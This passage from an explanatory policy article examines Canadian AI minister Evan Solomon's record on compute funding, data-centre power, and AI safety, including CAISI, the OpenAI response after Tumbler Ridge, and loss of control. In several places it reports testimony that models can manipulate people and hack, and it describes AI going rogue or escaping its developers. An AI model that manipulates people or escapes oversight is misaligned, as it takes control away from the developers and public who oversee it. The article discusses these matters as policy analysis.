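Most of the money for computing predates Solomon. Trudeau's 2024 budget allocated $2.4 billion to AI, mainly for computing power. Solomon told the science committee that the resulting compute strategy was worth $2 billion. It included a $300 million fund to help smaller companies pay for computing, which drew more than 1,000 applicants. Carney's first budget, in the fall of 2025, included $925.6 million for sovereign AI infrastructure, but The Canadian Press reported that $800 million of it had already been allocated, which leaves $125.6 million in new money.

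Brian McQuinn, who co-directs a research centre on AI and conflict at the University of Regina, told Global News that the budget money was "fairly small" given what data centres cost. The $700 million added to the access fund in June 2026 is a bigger commitment, since it more than triples the original fund.

The government expects private investors to pay for most of the construction. The partnerships it was finalizing in June would provide 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and could grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The strategy estimates that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, so the initial 850 megawatts would cover about 15%. Much of the rest would come from hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, most of them American. The United Arab Emirates is also investing in Canadian data infrastructure. Foreign capital can get data centres built sooner, but it weakens the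 claim to sovereignty if it comes with ownership.

Solomon has more to show in agreements. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, under which they plan to use common AI models, share infrastructure and do joint research. He showcased the alliance at the ALL IN conference in September, according to Hogg's *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026). Cullen moderated his panel with the German minister at the same conference. By November the two countries had announced support for Cohere's growth after its merger and an investment in LawZero, a Montreal AI safety non-profit, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026).

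Ottawa also has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to look for efficiencies in government. Conservative MP Tony Baldinelli asked Solomon whether there had been an open procurement process. Solomon said Cohere was going through the proper channels and that Canada was one of only four countries with a large language model, along with the United States, China and France. His list left out Germany, where Aleph Alpha was building its own models.

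### Where will the electricity come from?

The House heard from the sustainability researcher Hamish van der Ven and the data-centre company eStruxture in October 2025, but the notes from CBC (2025) don't include either one's argument. The general environmental objection to data centres is that they use a lot of electricity, and often water for cooling, when Canada also needs clean power to replace fossil fuels.

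The strategy cites a forecast that data centres' electricity use worldwide will more than double by 2030. Baldinelli told Solomon that one data centre could need 300 megawatts, as much as the small nuclear reactor under construction at Darlington, Ontario, can produce. Powering 5.5 gigawatts of computing would take about eighteen such reactors. Baldinelli also cited a study by Ontario's electricity operator, which found that the province would need to go from 42,000 to 88,000 megawatts to have a clean grid in 2050, at a cost of $400 billion.

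Solomon replied by listing projects, including $2 billion in federal money for Darlington and a transmission line in British Columbia. He added that provincial regulators decide who gets power, and that Alberta had released 1,200 megawatts for a data centre. He is right about the division of powers, but it means he cannot guarantee the electricity his plans require.

In its strategy, the government responds that Canada is a better place for data centres than most. Its cold climate reduces the need for cooling, and more than 83% of its electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources. The government promises to link new data centres to new clean power and to benefits for local communities. Building a data centre in Canada may well reduce emissions if it would otherwise be built in a country that burns more coal.

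But 83% is a national average. Quebec runs almost entirely on hydro, while Alberta, Solomon's example, relies mostly on natural gas. A data centre's effect on emissions depends on which power plants run more to supply it, and in Alberta those are likely to burn gas. The timing is also a problem, because the government expects the demand for 5.5 gigawatts by 2030 but its plan to double the electricity system runs to 2050. The government acknowledges in its strategy that the power available for large AI projects is limited today.

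## How does he answer warnings about AI safety?

Solomon says he takes all the risks of AI seriously and that new laws and better technology can deal with them. His answer is stronger for some risks than for others. For harm to users, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, the government has bills before Parliament. For misuse, such as AI-assisted hacking, it has police and security agencies but relies on AI companies to share what they know. Canada has no law written for loss of control, in which a very capable AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. For that risk, Solomon points to research and diplomacy.

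### Early calls for guardrails

In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada's fight was "not to scare people" about AI but to shape and lead it, the Saskatoon radio station CKOM reported. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, was due to meet him later that month and planned to urge him to regulate AI. Hinton's reasons were misinformation, job losses and advanced cyberattacks, according to a news summary on iask.ca (2025).

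That October, Valérie Pisano made a similar plea on The House for more guardrails. She heads Mila, which Ottawa funds to do AI research and help turn it into companies, so she is hardly an opponent of the technology. CBC's notes don't list the guardrails she wanted.

Hinton told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Canada should join with other medium-sized countries to regulate American technology companies, according to The Wire Report's *‘Godfather of AI’ says Canada must align with medium-sized countries* (2026). That would avoid Solomon's objection that it is a waste of time for Canada to regulate alone.

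### What can the safety institute do?

When someone asks Solomon about safety, he usually mentions the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI). The institute, an office inside the industry department, pays for research and works with similar institutes abroad. The Trudeau government created it in November 2024 with $50 million over five years, and the national strategy of June 2026 added another $50 million.

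Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes two streams of work at the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). In one, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds projects that scientists propose, including ten announced in June 2025. In the other, the National Research Council carries out projects for the government. It had started 13, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents. CAISI also joins other countries in testing models, and contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Some of its projects, such as those on AI-generated content in the justice system and bias against dialects, have little to do with the most capable models.

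The department's description of CAISI includes no power to demand access to a model, order changes to it or delay its release. CAISI deals with companies by agreement, as in its memorandum of understanding with Cohere. Solomon told senators the government had created it to understand the risks and "to put real guardrails in place". CAISI can work on understanding the risks, but only Parliament or a regulator can impose guardrails that companies must follow.

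Gabriel Alfour, the chief technology officer of the AI safety company Conjecture, made a related criticism before the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025. He considered public institutes like CAISI important, but said tests had already shown that some models could manipulate people and hack. He thought it was time to act on such results.

### Children, chatbots and deepfakes

The Senate questioned Solomon on 14 April 2026. Senator Chantal Petitclerc noted that AI platforms in Canada had no binding duties to protect children comparable to those in the European Union, and asked what the government was doing "right now". Solomon listed three bills, according to the Senate of Canada's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Justice Minister Sean Fraser had introduced one to make it a crime to share sexualized deepfakes of people without their consent. Solomon was going to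 introduce a privacy bill, and Marc Miller was going to introduce one on online harms. All three were relevant, but none was in force.

He was more cautious about bans. Senator Rodger Cuzner mentioned that a Liberal convention had just voted to keep children under 16 off chatbots and social media. Solomon replied that social media can be a lifeline for children in remote communities and for transgender children bullied by classmates. He wondered how a platform could check a child's age without collecting the data the government wants to protect, and whether a chatbot ban would cover video games with a chat function. He also worried that teenagers who had never used AI would fall behind those in Singapore.

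Two months later the government proposed an age limit for social media, with exceptions, but only duties of care for chatbots. Solomon's worry about falling behind applies mainly to chatbots, so the proposal is close to what he told the Senate.

### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

Eight people died in an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. They included children, an educator and two of the shooter's relatives, according to the episode notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast The House*. Later that month, it emerged that OpenAI had failed to tell police about troubling content from the shooter's account.

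Solomon gave the Senate his version of what followed. Within 48 hours he summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, where its senior team told him about the company's existing safety protocols. He was disappointed, demanded a meeting with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and got one. He said he had made five requests, and described these:

- OpenAI should consult Canadian mental health and legal experts when it decides whether to escalate a case.
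- It should contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police directly. Its system had been sending reports to the FBI.
- It should look again at what it had flagged over the past year.
- It should let CAISI assess its safety protocols.

In March he added the threat "protect our children or the hammer comes down", which Petitclerc later quoted back to him. OpenAI agreed that month to several steps on safety and accountability, according to The Vassy Kapelos Show's *OpenAI agrees to several steps to improve safety protocols, accountability*. By mid-April CAISI was examining the company's systems and was due to report to Solomon, who would then decide what kind of regulation was best.

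He got quick results without a law, but OpenAI's commitments were voluntary, and he described no penalty for breaking them. He has acknowledged this weakness. In Toronto Life's *Minister of AI Evan Solomon says Canada can't let Silicon Valley decide*, he said he did not want people like Altman making the rules, because nobody had elected them, but also that "we don't have any control" over them. When Senator David Arnot asked whether Canada would keep letting organizations set their own standards, Solomon said it would "not rely simply on self-regulation". The chatbot bill, C-34, would legally require crisis protocols for conversations about violence.

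The hardest problem is deciding when to call the police, and neither the voluntary deal nor the bill solves it. Solomon told senators that companies handle 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, even a very accurate system would flag many harmless people, and reporting them all would send their private conversations to the police. But if companies report only clear threats, they will miss some real ones.

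### Hacking with AI

Senator Claude Carignan asked Solomon about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public and was sharing it with a group called Glasswing, so that cybersecurity companies could find their own weaknesses first. Carignan wanted to know whether Canadian agencies would get access too.

Solomon said he had met Anthropic's senior leadership that morning and the talks were "very productive", but he could not say whether Canada was included. He said the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had published guidance for businesses that weekend and the Bank of Canada had met with major lenders.

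Canada can strengthen its defences and prosecute hackers, but Solomon says it had to negotiate for the model that would show where those defences were weak. Cooperation with allies helps somewhat. In October 2026, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed to share more information about the risks of frontier AI and to send sensitive material through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They also agreed to explore staff exchanges and joint evaluations.

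### September 2026: "We take all the risks seriously"

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

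Solomon responded the next day in Edmonton, where he was launching a $13 million AI literacy course. He acknowledged "real concerns" but said such warnings were not new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*. He cited the privacy bill and the new regulator as regulatory examples, and the work of Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who founded LawZero, as a technical one.

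A week later, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, someone asked him whether AI was an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he said, without answering yes or no. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) also reports that he called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". That day he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero.

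At the same conference, Cullen asked Solomon, his German counterpart and the founders of two AI companies about the industry's warnings. The exchange about existential risk may have taken place on that panel, but The Canadian Press does not name the questioner, and CBC's notes do not include the panelists' answers.

Solomon's main proposal for middle powers, an international "technology stability board", came out over the following days. He met with ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September and with his G7 counterparts on the 22nd to discuss it. The board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had suggested such a body the week before and compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators, but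 its recommendations are not legally binding. A similar board for AI could report that a model was dangerous, but a national government would have to stop the release. For most frontier models that would be the American government, and President Trump strongly opposed calls for action.

When reporters asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading this effort, Solomon said it was "advocating alongside our partners" and brought up the proposed chatbot rules. But he claimed a "very leading" role in funding Bengio's work, with $150 million, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). The $150 million is presumably Canada's half of the joint investment.

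### Has his position changed?

By November, Solomon was willing to describe loss of control in his own words. A reporter in Vancouver asked him whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. He replied that much AI is already regulated, since nobody can sell an AI medical device without approval. But he called the "alignment problem" at the frontier, where "we think it's going to do one thing and it goes rogue", "a real concern". Jäger's *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (2026) reports the exchange.

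His tone had changed a good deal since the speech about not scaring people. He had heard the warnings much earlier, in February 2026, when the Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault asked him about companies' statements that AI could surpass human intelligence, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

Solomon's position on international rules has changed in substance. In June 2025 he doubted that international constraints on AI could work, partly because of "leakages". Fifteen months later he was promoting an international body to test models before release, although Washington remained opposed. This fits his dislike of acting alone, but not his earlier doubt that countries could act together. The other substantive change is on chatbots, for which he had announced no rules before Tumbler Ridge.

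His position on domestic law for frontier models has hardly changed. He said in 2025 that his regulatory focus would be privacy and data protection. In November 2026, when he set out Canada's domestic response to rogue AI, he began with the right to delete personal data, the removal of deepfakes and limits on surveillance pricing.

### Would privacy law and research prevent loss of control?

Several witnesses had told the ethics committee that nobody knows how to control the systems that AI companies are trying to build. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, said in December 2025 that control methods were "lagging drastically" behind what AI can do, and that no binding safety rules existed. In early 2026, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, said tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", because developers train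 modern AI on data rather than programming it line by line, and do not fully understand the result. Developers can only approximately give systems the right goals, and he thought a small error could be fatal in a superintelligent system, one much smarter than people at everything. He did not expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

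Privacy law does little about this danger because it governs what organizations do with personal information. A company could comply fully with Solomon's privacy bill while training a system it could not control. As their main provisions stand, neither that bill nor the chatbot bill would require companies to prove that a frontier model is controllable before releasing it.

The research is more relevant. Solomon replied in November that "to solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI". LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI, a new kind of system that Bengio believes would be incapable by design of going rogue. Solomon has described it to senators as an AI that could police other AI systems. Krueger, who studied under Bengio, is much more pessimistic about technical solutions, but his view is a forecast. The committee also heard some support for Solomon's approach from Anthony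 Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. He recommended that Canada support AI tools designed from the start to be reliable and controllable.

Aguirre also wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until there is evidence that it can be controlled and the public accepts it. Leahy asked Canada to ban its development at home and negotiate an international ban. A Senate committee heard a similar request in April 2026, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026). Timing is the reason for wanting a ban as well as research. Krueger thought superintelligence was about five years away. If he is right, Scientist AI would have to work within that time, and the leading companies would then have to adopt it, which Canada cannot make them do.

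Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, suggested that Canada could act sooner by requiring safety tests before anyone may sell an AI product in the country, as with drugs. He expected American companies to threaten to leave and then stay, as OpenAI did in the European Union. That is a good answer to Solomon's worry about acting alone, at least for chatbots and other consumer products. It is weaker for loss of control, because a system could escape its developers in California before anyone tried to sell it in Canada. Preventing that would take rules in the country where the developers work, so Solomon's international board is more relevant than his privacy bill, provided the United States takes part.
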